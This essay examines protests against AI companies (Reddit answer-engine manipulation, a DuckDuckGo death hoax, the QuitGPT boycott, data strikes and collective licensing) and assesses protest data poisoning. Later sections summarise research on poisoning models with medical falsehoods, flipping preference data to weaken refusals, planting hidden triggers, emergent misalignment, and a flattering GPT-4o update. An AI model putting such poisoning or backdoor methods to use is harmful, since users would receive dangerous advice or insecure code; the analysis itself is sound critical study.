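Companies use the same weakness to sell products. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and longevity, had accused sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of secretly posting there to influence chatbots. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the journalist behind the hot dog stunt described AI answers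 that drew on a company's fake study of its own medical product.

Marketers call this answer engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the practice of getting websites to the top of search results. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on your perspective. Both use the same technique of putting text where AI search will find it and relying on the model to repeat it.

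A peptide company needs people to believe the answer and never learn where it came from. Protesters, however, need someone to notice the mistake and publicise it, because users who believe a false answer have no reason to think less of the product. An absurd claim therefore suits protesters better than a plausible one. It is also less likely to deceive anyone into harmful action, though a false report of a president's death could still frighten people or move markets before anyone checked it.

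Reddit has a commercial reason to fight the marketers, because OpenAI and Google pay for access to its posts. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes stealth advertising meant for the two companies' chatbots as a new kind of spam. Reddit told AdNews that it now uses language models to detect coordinated fake behaviour. It said recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day, have caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. These figures cover spam in general, so they don't show how much text planted for chatbots gets through.

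A platform can exempt satire from its rules, as Reddit did, but AI companies are unlikely to make the same exception in their defences. A search product that gives less weight to new forum posts, or requires two independent sources before reporting a death, stops both jokes and advertisements. Protesters therefore face defences that companies would build anyway to keep advertisers out. Some of these defences also harm honest users. People with real questions about hormone treatment can no longer start a discussion on r/biohackers, and if AI companies stopped retrieving forum posts, contributors could no longer affect answers by deleting or withholding them.

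### Whether embarrassment is leverage

The rabies campaign harmed a company's technology, as the definition of data leverage requires, but it made no demands of the company. The moderator's motive was hatred of generative AI, which suggests no demand except that companies abandon the technology. Poison Fountain's organisers offer AI companies no bargain either. DuckDuckGo did change Search Assist in response to the campaign, but the change was meant to help it resist future hoaxes.

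DuckDuckGo was also an odd company to hurt. It has 0.67% of the search market, compared with Google's 91.25%, and it lets people turn its AI answers off. Dellinger (2026) pointed out in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that the company's AI features run on models from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. The mistake mainly embarrassed DuckDuckGo, and the developers of those models had nothing to retrain.

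The same facts could have made DuckDuckGo unusually sensitive to pressure. It had been advertising itself as a refuge from AI search, and that month it had launched a "No AI" browser extension. It had also reported a 30% rise in installations of its app. Dellinger called the AI feature an "unnecessary own goal" for a company in that position. A campaign asking DuckDuckGo to switch AI answers off by default would have made a demand that the company could meet and had reason to consider, but it would have put little pressure on Google or OpenAI.

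For a larger company, the damage would have to come from a gradual loss of trust. Ford predicts that people will rely less on AI for information, but he also thinks AI companies will tolerate some poisoning because the rest of Reddit is so useful to them. Nobody appears to have measured whether DuckDuckGo lost any users because of the rabies story.

Protesters who did want to bargain would have trouble keeping up the pressure, because the company can correct each embarrassing answer once it hears about it. They would need a steady supply of new stories that AI search repeats. They also couldn't reliably offer to undo the damage in return for a concession, because copies such as WKNA49's would stay online after they deleted their own posts.

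The posts could have a more lasting effect if developers later train models on them, but they would have to get through filtering and compete with everything else written on the subject. For Trump, that includes news reports about the hoax and extensive evidence that he was alive after 7 June. A model is more likely to learn about Dr. Poi Sonai's death because he has no real biography to contradict his obituary, though it may learn of him only as the internet joke that Google's summary already described.

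## Whether companies give way

DuckDuckGo corrected its answer about the president's death, but nobody had asked it for anything more. To win a concession, protesters must make clear what they want and convince the company that they can and will do damage. Somebody must also be able to call off the action, because a company has no reason to concede if it expects the damage to continue regardless. Managers must be able to trace the damage to the protest, or they may attribute it to a competitor.

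The volunteer moderators who went on strike at Stack Overflow in 2023 had a demand the company could grant, did daily work the site depended on, and could go back to that work. Most campaigns over data have lacked at least one of these conditions.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI, began in late January 2026. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, its founders were dozens of left-leaning people in their teens and twenties. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump. They also objected that ICE, the US immigration agency, screened résumés with a tool built on OpenAI's technology.

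The boycott grew after 27 February. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to guarantee that it would not use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. In an interview in *Raving Against the Machine*, a QuitGPT organiser asked OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political groups, and asked the company to refuse both military uses. The boycott would end only when the organisers had verified that OpenAI had met these demands.

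The campaign therefore had clear demands and people who could declare it over. Its size is uncertain. In early February, it had about 17,000 sign-ups. It later claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, a figure that Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026) described as unverified. By early March it claimed 2.5 million, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explained that this figure included people who had only pledged to stop or shared news of their boycott on social media.

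Independent figures show a real but brief shock. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported estimates by the app-data firm Sensor Tower that almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. Daily users in the United States fell by 13% that Saturday and by another 5% on Sunday. Much of this was probably the usual weekend dip, since the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday.

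*Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from Apptopia, another app-data firm, gives each app's share of daily users among the leading chatbot apps in the United States.

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | about 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share had been falling from 57% since August 2025, mostly because Google's Gemini was growing. The drop in March was about the same as the drop between January and February, which came almost entirely before the Pentagon deal. Apptopia reported that the whole market grew by 5% in March, so ChatGPT's daily American users fell by only about 3%. The effect on Claude is much easier to see, although some of its new users must have come from other apps or kept ChatGPT as well.

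OpenAI kept growing after the boycott. According to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), ChatGPT's weekly users rose from more than 900 million in February to more than 1.2 billion in December, and its paying subscribers rose from more than 50 million to more than 100 million. The December subscriber figure includes business subscriptions, which OpenAI counted separately in February. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but there is no sign of a loss large enough to make OpenAI give way.

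### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract. On 2 March, three days after making the deal, it announced new wording, which it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new wording bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from other companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

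The addition partly met one of QuitGPT's demands, though it is unclear how a court would interpret "intentionally". It did not change the clause on autonomous weapons, which forbids the AI to direct them only where law or policy requires human control. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messaging that week had raised further questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

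Lost data cannot explain the change, because conversations withheld over a weekend would not have affected any model for weeks or months. Lost revenue is not a good explanation either. If a million people had cancelled the $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost $60 million a quarter. That is 0.6% of its quarterly revenue later in the year, which was $10 billion according to Mediasat's *OpenAI повідомила про понад 100 млн платних користувачів ChatGPT* (2026).

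Bad publicity fits the timing better. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal. He thought it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Customers were only one source of the bad publicity. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* mentions that AI companies' employees were also pressing them for explanations. Anthropic's refusal also let people compare the two companies. The boycott probably helped, but nobody can say how much.

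OpenAI would have had trouble measuring the boycott in its own accounts, because many subscribers leave anyway. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, used American card data to report that the biggest AI providers keep fewer than half their subscribers for a year. If ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers left at that rate, around two million would go in an ordinary month. A company can ask people why they are leaving, but even a clear answer may overstate what a concession would win back. When Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, cancelled, OpenAI asked him in an exit survey what could have kept him, and he told the company not to support "the fascist regime". He had also grown frustrated with ChatGPT's coding.

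The demand about donations failed. The organisers later started QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* campaign against Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation and is backed by Brockman, OpenAI's president. They and more than 50 other groups ask politicians to refuse the fund's money. Politicians may be easier to persuade than Brockman because they need votes from the campaign's supporters.

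### Terms that allowed AI training

Companies have more clearly given way when customers objected to AI training itself. In August 2023, customers of Zoom, the video-call service, noticed terms that seemed to let the company train AI on their calls. Within a week, Zoom changed the terms to rule out training AI on customers' audio, video and chats. The file-transfer service WeTransfer removed a clause about machine learning in July 2025 after similar complaints.

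Both companies gave way in disputes over customers' data because they risked losing those customers' trust and then their business, not because they were short of data. Both handle confidential material, and their customers can easily use another service.

People with fewer alternatives have won fewer concessions. In 2024, under pressure from regulators, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts, but it went ahead in 2025 while letting people object. Anthropic in 2025 and GitHub in 2026 made training on individual users' data the default. GitHub exempted its business plans, whose buyers can negotiate a contract.

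An older success came from a petition with 50,000 signatures, which Casilli (2018), in *Why Facebook users’ “strikes” don’t work (and how can we fix them)?*, credits with ending Beacon. This Facebook feature, introduced in 2007, told people's friends what they had bought on other sites. Facebook finally closed it in 2009 as part of a legal settlement, so the petition was not the only cause.

In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data, journalists and anonymous users called a series of Facebook strikes. One call listed 17 demands, including that the company's leaders testify to Congress. Casilli thinks these strikes failed because their organisers had no community behind them and relied on a tactic that is burdensome and hard to coordinate. Users who won something had usually organised through existing groups and turned to lobbying or the courts.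 In 2016, for example, protests led India's telecoms regulator to ban Free Basics, Facebook's free but limited internet service.

Some technology workers have less faith in legal methods. For *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) asked current and former Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in protests to rank 37 tactics. They put lawsuits, complaints to regulators and lobbying among the least effective. Only five people completed the full ranking, and they were judging tactics for employees, not users, so this is weak evidence against Casilli's view of users.

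According to Abdalla's history of worker protests, Google's employees helped end Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and got the company not to renew Maven, a military AI contract. Such victories then became rarer, partly because companies retaliated against protesters and signed contracts that they could not cancel under pressure from workers. An AI company and a platform could similarly sign a data licence that neither could cancel under pressure from users.

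### Announced strikes and hidden poison

Strikers lose little by announcing their plans. If 10,000 doctors tell an AI company that they will stop writing about medicine online, the company still won't have what they would have written. A warning weakens a strike only when the strikers plan to delete existing posts, because the company can copy the posts first.

Poisoners can't bargain with a company that doesn't know about the poisoning, but announcing it makes their data easier to filter out.

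In 2021, Vincent and colleagues imagined an "antidote" as a way round this. The group would admit that it had poisoned some data but reveal which data only in return for a concession. If the company had not yet trained on the data, the antidote would be a list of the bad items. If forum members hid 1,000 false posts among 100,000, a company that couldn't find them might have to drop the whole forum, while one with the list could keep the 99,000 sound posts. The list is worth no more to the company than those posts, and much less if the company has a copy of the forum from before the poisoning.

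A list of the posts would not repair a model already trained on them. The poisoners' knowledge could still help remove a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues nearly removed one by training the model on examples that directly opposed it. If the damage were more general, the company might have to retrain the model or return to an older one, and the group could do nothing to prevent that.

The group would also have to prove its claim, because anyone can claim to have poisoned a dataset. A sample would be good proof, but it would show the company what to look for. The company could not check that the list of poisoned data was complete, and the group might keep some poison back for a second demand. Any member could leak the list for free. Paying would encourage imitators, which gives the company a reason to refuse even when paying is cheaper. In many places, the demand might also count as extortion.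 Nobody appears to have tried this on an AI company.

### Leaving the strike to others

Suppose a strike would win a privacy policy worth $20 to every user, and joining it costs each striker $5 in inconvenience. The table shows what one person gains or loses.

| | The strike wins | The strike fails |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the strike | $15 | −$5 |
| Stays out | $20 | $0 |

In both columns, the person is $5 better off staying out. Joining is worthwhile only if there is more than a 25% chance that this one person decides whether the strike succeeds, because only then is the expected gain greater than $5. That might well be true of one of ten expert graders, but it is not true of one of a million chatbot users.

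This is the free-rider problem. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of how fans organise to influence algorithms, explains that Mancur Olson expected it to be worse in large groups because they are harder to organise, their members are harder to persuade, and each member has less to gain from taking part. Olson's remedies were leadership, organisation and rewards for those who join.

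*A Short Guide* points out that switching chatbots has become easy, but that alone doesn't give a selfish person enough reason to join a boycott. Even if joining cost only 10 cents, that person would need a 0.5% chance of changing the outcome. Large boycotts therefore depend on people who want to take a stand or were already unhappy with the product. The unhappy ones are easy to recruit, but the company might have lost them without a campaign.

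Organisers can also show people that others are taking part. For *Out of Site*, Li et al. (2019) built a browser extension that gave boycotters live figures on their campaign's progress. Earlier research had found that people are less likely to free-ride when everyone can see what each person contributes, but that a low total puts newcomers off. The researchers therefore started the count with their pilot testers' activity. QuitGPT's organisers had the same reason to display a large number, which may be why they counted people who had only posted about the boycott.

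A data strike is harder to display. Vincent and colleagues suggested showing participants how much data a technology had lost, say 3%. Only the company knows that figure for an AI model, and it has no reason to publish it.

### When the AI company is only the buyer

QuitGPT's supporters were customers of the company that had signed the Pentagon contract, while the protesters on Stack Overflow and Reddit were using platforms that had AI companies as customers. A strike on a platform first hurts the platform, which loses posts, visitors and advertising. The AI company loses part of one of its many sources of text and may be able to replace it with other text, including synthetic text.

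Platforms have a reason to refuse contributors a veto over AI training, because they could lose licence fees. After the protests on both sites, the platforms still controlled the licensing.

Contracts delay the pressure further. Reddit's early licences ran for two to three years, so a strike in the first year might not have reduced the payments. A strike would matter most shortly before renewal, when the buyer decides what another few years of new posts are worth. Contributors would have to know the renewal date, which companies seldom publish, and keep up the strike until then.

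Stack Overflow's contributors could instead put their demands to OpenAI. But OpenAI had no contract with them to renegotiate, and few of them could hurt it except as customers, by cancelling ChatGPT.

### Data unions and collective licences

A permanent organisation could supply much of what loose campaigns lack. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that writers, researchers, online communities and ordinary users pool their data and let trusted representatives negotiate over it. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so when many people compete to sell it, its price falls towards zero. A body that represents most of them can refuse that price, negotiate over what a company may do with the data and what the company must report, and resume supply once the two sides agree.

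The plan works only if AI companies can't get the same material elsewhere, so the pools would also have to block unlicensed routes to it. Members need some estimate of what their data is worth to recognise a good offer. The three researchers think the law may be the most basic obstacle. Independent producers who agree on a price can look like a cartel, so they may hesitate to organise for fear of antitrust action. The researchers ask regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission to declare such bargaining lawful. They also concede that a large enough bloc of sellers could itself become an unhealthy cartel.

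No union of ordinary users seems to have won terms from an AI company by late 2026. Copyright holders have got further. In September 2025, the Swedish music rights society STIM began offering AI companies a collective licence for its members' songs. That month, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

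The authors' leverage came from copyright law, since they could not withhold books Anthropic already had. That leverage was limited, because the judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use and left only the piracy claims for trial. Forum users have even less leverage, because they have usually given the platform a permanent licence to their posts.

Pressure over data may also lead platforms to close their data to everyone. Vincent and colleagues warned in 2021 that a company might respond to data leverage by removing public access to protect its dominance. Stack Overflow and Reddit have restricted access since then, though mainly to make AI developers pay. Universities and small competitors often can't afford the licences that OpenAI and Google can. Closed platforms therefore make it harder to build the competitors that conscious data contribution is supposed to help.

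Individuals may withdraw too. *A Short Guide* advises people to consider publishing less on the open web, or using stricter licences, until the rules on scraping are clearer. Readers as well as AI companies would lose that writing. Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect a similar retreat if nobody bargains, because people may stop sharing their work publicly if they see it mainly enriching a few companies. They suggest that data pools could use open licences that exclude only the market leaders. This would keep the material available to researchers and small developers, but somebody would have to stop the leaders from obtaining it through a smaller company.

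## Whether protest poisoning makes models less safe and whether it can be justified

Users who withdraw their writing deprive other people of something useful, while users who poison data may expose other people to something harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code from the targeted company's chatbot. Researchers have produced several such harms in experiments, but only one of them seems to have reached a working product because of a protest.

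| Possible harm | Shown in experiments | Seen in a product because of a protest |
|---|---|---|
| False answers on health or public events | Yes, through training data and web search | Yes, through web search |
| Insecure code | Yes, through false ratings and corrections | No known case |
| Weakened refusals | Yes, through altered preference data | No known case |
| Hidden triggers | Yes, through pretraining and fine-tuning | No known case |
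| Wider misalignment | Yes, mainly through fine-tuning | No known case |

It is still conjecture that protesters' text could do any of this through the training data of a commercial model.

### False answers, insecure code and weakened refusals

False answers are most worrying in medicine. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation made models produce more harmful output. In a training set of a trillion tokens, that would be 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. A determined campaign could write that much, though the developer's filters would probably remove most of it.

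Ordinary tests may not reveal the damage. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. The medical study therefore proposes checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes a similar problem in models trained further on falsehoods. The false beliefs persisted when the researchers changed the form of the question and, to a lesser extent, in other languages. Yet tests of truthfulness and harmlessness showed no significant change in six of eight comparisons.

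TechRadar argues that systems in hospitals and banks are more exposed than ChatGPT because they often rely on narrower datasets and have fewer security checks. But a protester's web page is unlikely to enter a hospital's private records. Poisoned text is more likely to arrive through a general model the hospital has bought or downloaded, or through web pages its software fetches. *Embracing Large Language Models* describes hidden instructions in fetched material as a more pressing risk for such tools than poisoned training data. The rabies story also reached people through web search.

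Insecure code can do harm before anyone notices it. For example, a programmer may copy it into a shop's website, allowing thieves to steal customers' card details. In the MIT experiment with false ratings, writing insecure code was the only planted behaviour that lasted when the model answered in its own words. However, models have always trained on plenty of buggy code, because programmers publish it by accident every day.

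Preference data teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. *SAFER* (2025) tested the effect of reversing selected preferences in the data used to train small reward models, which predict the answers people prefer. Reversing 5% of the comparisons made these models noticeably worse at judging safety, while their scores on ordinary chat held steady. The researchers chose which comparisons to reverse by looking inside the reward model, which no user of a commercial chatbot can do. Other researchers had shown in 2023 that poisoned human feedback can plant a hidden way to bypass a model's refusals.

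Hidden triggers would be the hardest of these harms to find. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites an earlier study in which behaviours planted during pretraining often persisted through later training, including one planted by poisoning only 0.001% of the data. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent, so a company could test such an agent for weeks without seeing the command.

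Protesters have little reason to plant a hidden trigger in a model or to make a chatbot help people build weapons. Neither change harms the company until somebody exploits it, and then the victims are mostly other people. These changes matter here mainly because someone with worse motives might use a protest to make them.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

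*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two comparison datasets that did not have this effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure answers, but to users who had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suspected that the difference was malice. A model is behaving like a bad character when it secretly gives people dangerous code, but not when it supplies examples for a class.

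Many teams have since reproduced the result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes it in models fine-tuned on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The team also produced the effect by rewarding wrong answers, without showing the model any examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice, after which 17–35% of the models' answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists further cases in several model families, some from training data that looked harmless.

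Researchers disagree about why narrow bad training makes a model misbehave more widely. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They think the model learns many characters during pretraining and that narrow bad training brings out a nasty one. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the comparison with a change of character. They used the original model's internal representations to measure the distance between a question and the bad training data, and found that a model behaved worse when that distance was smaller. The average rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73.

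The two accounts predict different harms from training a model on bad code. If the code brings out a nasty character in the model, customers asking about anything could suffer. If the effect depends on how closely a request resembles the bad code, programmers would see most of the trouble.

The amount of bad data also matters. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data to cause even mild misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that such mixtures can hide the problem. Models trained on ordinary chat mixed with up to 90% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when asked for answers formatted like code, GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and some misalignment remained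 when the share was only 5%.

Further training can also appear to repair a model on the usual tests while some misalignment remains. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat and still got misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when they asked for answers in the code format. If the same thing happened in a product with a billion users, even that low rate would produce many misaligned answers.

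### How Poison Fountain's code compares

Poison Fountain's buggy code sounds like the data in the 2025 experiment, but it differs in ways that make broad misalignment unlikely.

The experiment used conversations in which an assistant gave a user insecure code, whereas Poison Fountain supplies files with no user or assistant in them. A model pretrained on these files learns that faulty code exists, which it would have learned anyway. Many of the bugs may also be ordinary mistakes, such as a loop that stops too early, rather than security holes that could suggest malice.

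Vetter and colleagues tested how much the form of the text matters, using stories and opinion pieces about villains and domination rather than code. Models fine-tuned on human-written documents often became incoherent but did not reliably become misaligned. When the models were instead fine-tuned on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same material, misalignment rose to as much as 10.4%, with little incoherence. The researchers could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written wording made the difference. Poison Fountain's code may share one of these features, since it is presumably machine-written.

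The quantities differ even more. In the original experiment, the bad answers were the whole fine-tuning dataset. If a developer's pretraining data contained 500 billion tokens of code, Poison Fountain would have to supply 25 billion of them to make up even 5%, and the developer would then train the model on many good answers. The finding that a near-constant number of documents can plant a backdoor doesn't apply here, because Poison Fountain's code has no trigger.

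The number of harmful examples in the training data is at best a rough guide to how misaligned a model becomes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that training on one 5% subset of the harmful examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to only 20%. A small amount of faulty code could therefore do more harm than its size suggests, but Poison Fountain's organisers would need access to the model to identify that code.

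A developer could also accidentally turn poisoned code into the kind of data that has caused misalignment in experiments, which is bad advice from an assistant. This would happen if a model that rewrites web pages for training converted the scraped code into questions and answers without testing it. Nobody has reported this happening.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that changing how much a model read about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems during pretraining changed its behaviour before any narrow fine-tuning. The improvement did not protect against emergent misalignment, which appeared in all four models after fine-tuning on bad advice. Still, the pretraining result suggests that a campaign's manifestos and stories about evil machines, like decades of science fiction, might influence a model's behaviour more than the broken loops it plants.

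### Other bad data, and cover for attackers

Protesters are a small source of bad data compared with people who produce it for a living. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models, and reports finding the network's material in Common Crawl. Supplement sellers plant recommendations for profit, and honest people publish errors by accident.

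Developers would therefore face nearly the same filtering problem even if there were no protesters. This weakens the claim that protest poisoning seriously endangers AI safety, but it doesn't excuse the protesters, because harm done by others doesn't justify adding to it. Protest can also add errors to subjects that had few. For example, few other texts may contradict a false claim about a rare disease, and propaganda networks have no particular interest in the subject.

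Public campaigns might help malicious actors by teaching them methods or by hiding what they do. The first risk seems small, because researchers publish poisoning methods in far more detail than protesters do, and Hu and colleagues have released their code. But Vincent and colleagues worried in 2021 that their own research could backfire. They noted that hate groups already exploit "data voids", search terms for which few good pages exist, by filling them with hateful material. They suggested designing poisoning tools for narrow uses, such as altering only the kinds of image that matter to one company.

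A more plausible danger is that protest poisoning gives cover to attackers. A website owner who joins Poison Fountain links to material that anonymous strangers control, and an owner who checked it in January may not know what it contains in June. If the organisers, or someone who broke into their server, replaced simple bugs with text that planted a backdoor, hundreds of well-meaning sites could help distribute it. An attacker who got caught could also claim to be protesting.

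There is no evidence that any of this has happened. Publicity also helps defenders, because a developer that blocks the sites taking part in a public campaign also blocks any backdoor hidden there. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may prefer sites that draw less attention.

### Withholding careful feedback

A data strike involves no false data, but it could still make a model less safe if the strikers are the users whose judgement kept it safe. Suppose 1,000 users compare two answers about an extreme diet. Six hundred careful users prefer the answer that warns of the risks, and 400 prefer the one that encourages the diet. If half of the careful users stop rating answers, the company's data will favour the encouraging answer by 400 to 300.

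No published experiment seems to have tested whether protest poisoning makes models less safe. It is plausible, because even users' honest ratings probably helped make a GPT-4o update too flattering. People who object to AI companies may also be more alert than average to how a chatbot can harm someone, though that is a guess.

Companies have other sources of safety data, including paid raters who follow written rules, so a strike by ordinary users would probably do little to make models less safe. A strike by specialists could do more. If the toxicologists who test a model's answers about poisons stop work, the company may release the model without knowing how dangerous it is.

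Strikers can reduce this risk in ways that poisoners can't. They can tell the company which data it is losing, so that it can delay a release or hire other experts. They can also keep reporting dangerous answers while withholding everything else, much as striking nurses keep emergency wards open.

### Sabotage as a safety measure

Poison Fountain's organisers respond to the safety objection by arguing that a worse model is a safer one, because they believe machine intelligence threatens the human species. They consider some wrong answers acceptable if poisoning delays its development. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% could reasonably accept this argument. Its weakest part is the assumption that poisoning would reduce the danger.

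For that to happen, the poison would have to reduce the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as planning or finding security holes. Experiments mostly show that poisoned models keep their abilities. Hu and colleagues' largest agents did as well on general tests with a backdoor as without one, and the poisoned medical models kept their benchmark scores. One of Dubiński and colleagues' models gave sinister answers to questions about fishing trips after training on poisonous fish recipes, but lost no accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness. These models were about as capable as before and less trustworthy, which is the opposite of what people who fear powerful, badly behaved machines would want.

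The comparison is not entirely fair to Poison Fountain, because the researchers designed most of that poison to go unnoticed, while Poison Fountain's organisers want general damage. Such damage would make models less capable, but no campaign has come close to poisoning the share of training data needed to cause it.

The harm would also fall on the wrong people. The largest developers have the best filters and the most licensed data. A university or small company that trains on public web collections has less of both, so poison that gets past its filters may never reach a model at OpenAI or Google. The people who use the smaller developers' models would get the wrong answers. If poisoning had any effect on competition, it would probably widen the lead of the companies the organisers most fear. Tanner, Vered and Cadman (2026) defend some data poisoning in *In the face of rampant AI*, but they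 concede that people trust AI systems too much and so may keep relying on a model after it has become unreliable.

No AI company is known to have delayed a model because of protest poisoning. A developer that found its model had become worse at programming could remove or replace the bad code and train again, which would take time and money. A delay of a few weeks would do little for safety unless somebody used those weeks to make the next model safer, and the engineers cleaning the data might otherwise have been doing that safety work.

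Better filtering could cancel the effect completely. It might even leave models safer than they would have been without the Poison Fountain campaign, since a filter built to catch protesters' poison may also catch material planted by propagandists and criminals. This is a poor argument for joining, because filters trained on conspicuous poison may miss the subtle kind, and companies can already use material from propagandists and advertisers to improve their filters.

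The organisers turned to poison because they think AI has spread too far for regulation to stop it. But poison can't affect models that have already been trained and downloaded, so their argument against regulation also applies to poisoning future training data.

Another argument for sabotage is that visible failures would frighten the public and lead governments to act. This is possible, and jokes such as the rabies story are more likely to have this effect than hidden bugs because people notice them. But it would work only if the public blamed the companies rather than the saboteurs. Governments might instead pass tougher laws against poisoning and leave AI development unchanged.

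### The civil-disobedience argument

Tanner, Vered and Cadman of Monash University argued in The Conversation in April 2026 that data poisoning may be ethical, even where it is illegal, if AI companies violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe work with the state's approval. They compared it with the Alabama bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat, and with sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls. They also quoted the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

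Protest poisoning is more like putting salt in a hotel's sugar bowl, which spoils a guest's coffee to hurt the hotel, than like the bus boycott. The boycotters refused to use a service, so the boycott's counterpart is a data strike or a campaign like QuitGPT.

Rawls also set conditions for civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He described it as a public, non-violent and conscientious act that breaks the law to change laws or policies. Those who do it accept the legal consequences, which shows they respect the law in general. They should normally have tried legal means first, and they should not injure innocent people.

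Most data poisoning fails the test of openness. Poison Fountain has announced its aims in public, but its organisers are anonymous and participating sites conceal the links. Secrecy is hard to avoid, because a company can remove whatever it knows to be false. Illegal acts can be justified even when they are secret, and few would now condemn the people who hid escaped slaves in the United States. But their secrecy was meant to save the people they hid and deceived only those who meant them harm, while poisoned data also deceives the person who asks the chatbot a question.

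Whether the harm is proportionate depends on the method. An artist who alters her own pictures with Nightshade harms only a developer that trains on them, and perhaps that developer's customers. Tanner and colleagues mention an even milder case, a tool called Silverer that the Australian Federal Police helped develop. It lets people alter personal photographs so that others can't use them for deepfakes. These uses resemble self-defence more than civil disobedience, and need much less justification than planting false medical claims to prevent unemployment.

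The benefits have to be likely as well as large. Tanner and colleagues list grave harms that poisoning might help to prevent, including mass unemployment, child abuse and suicide, but they don't explain how a worse chatbot would prevent them. They also repeat the exaggerated claim that 250 documents could compromise models of any size. In *AI poisoning*, a Polish reply to their essay, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that poisoning counts as resistance, because most attacks reach few people, companies update their defences, and AI tools keep improving, which is what threatens artists. Wilkowski reasons that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some of its most critical purposes.

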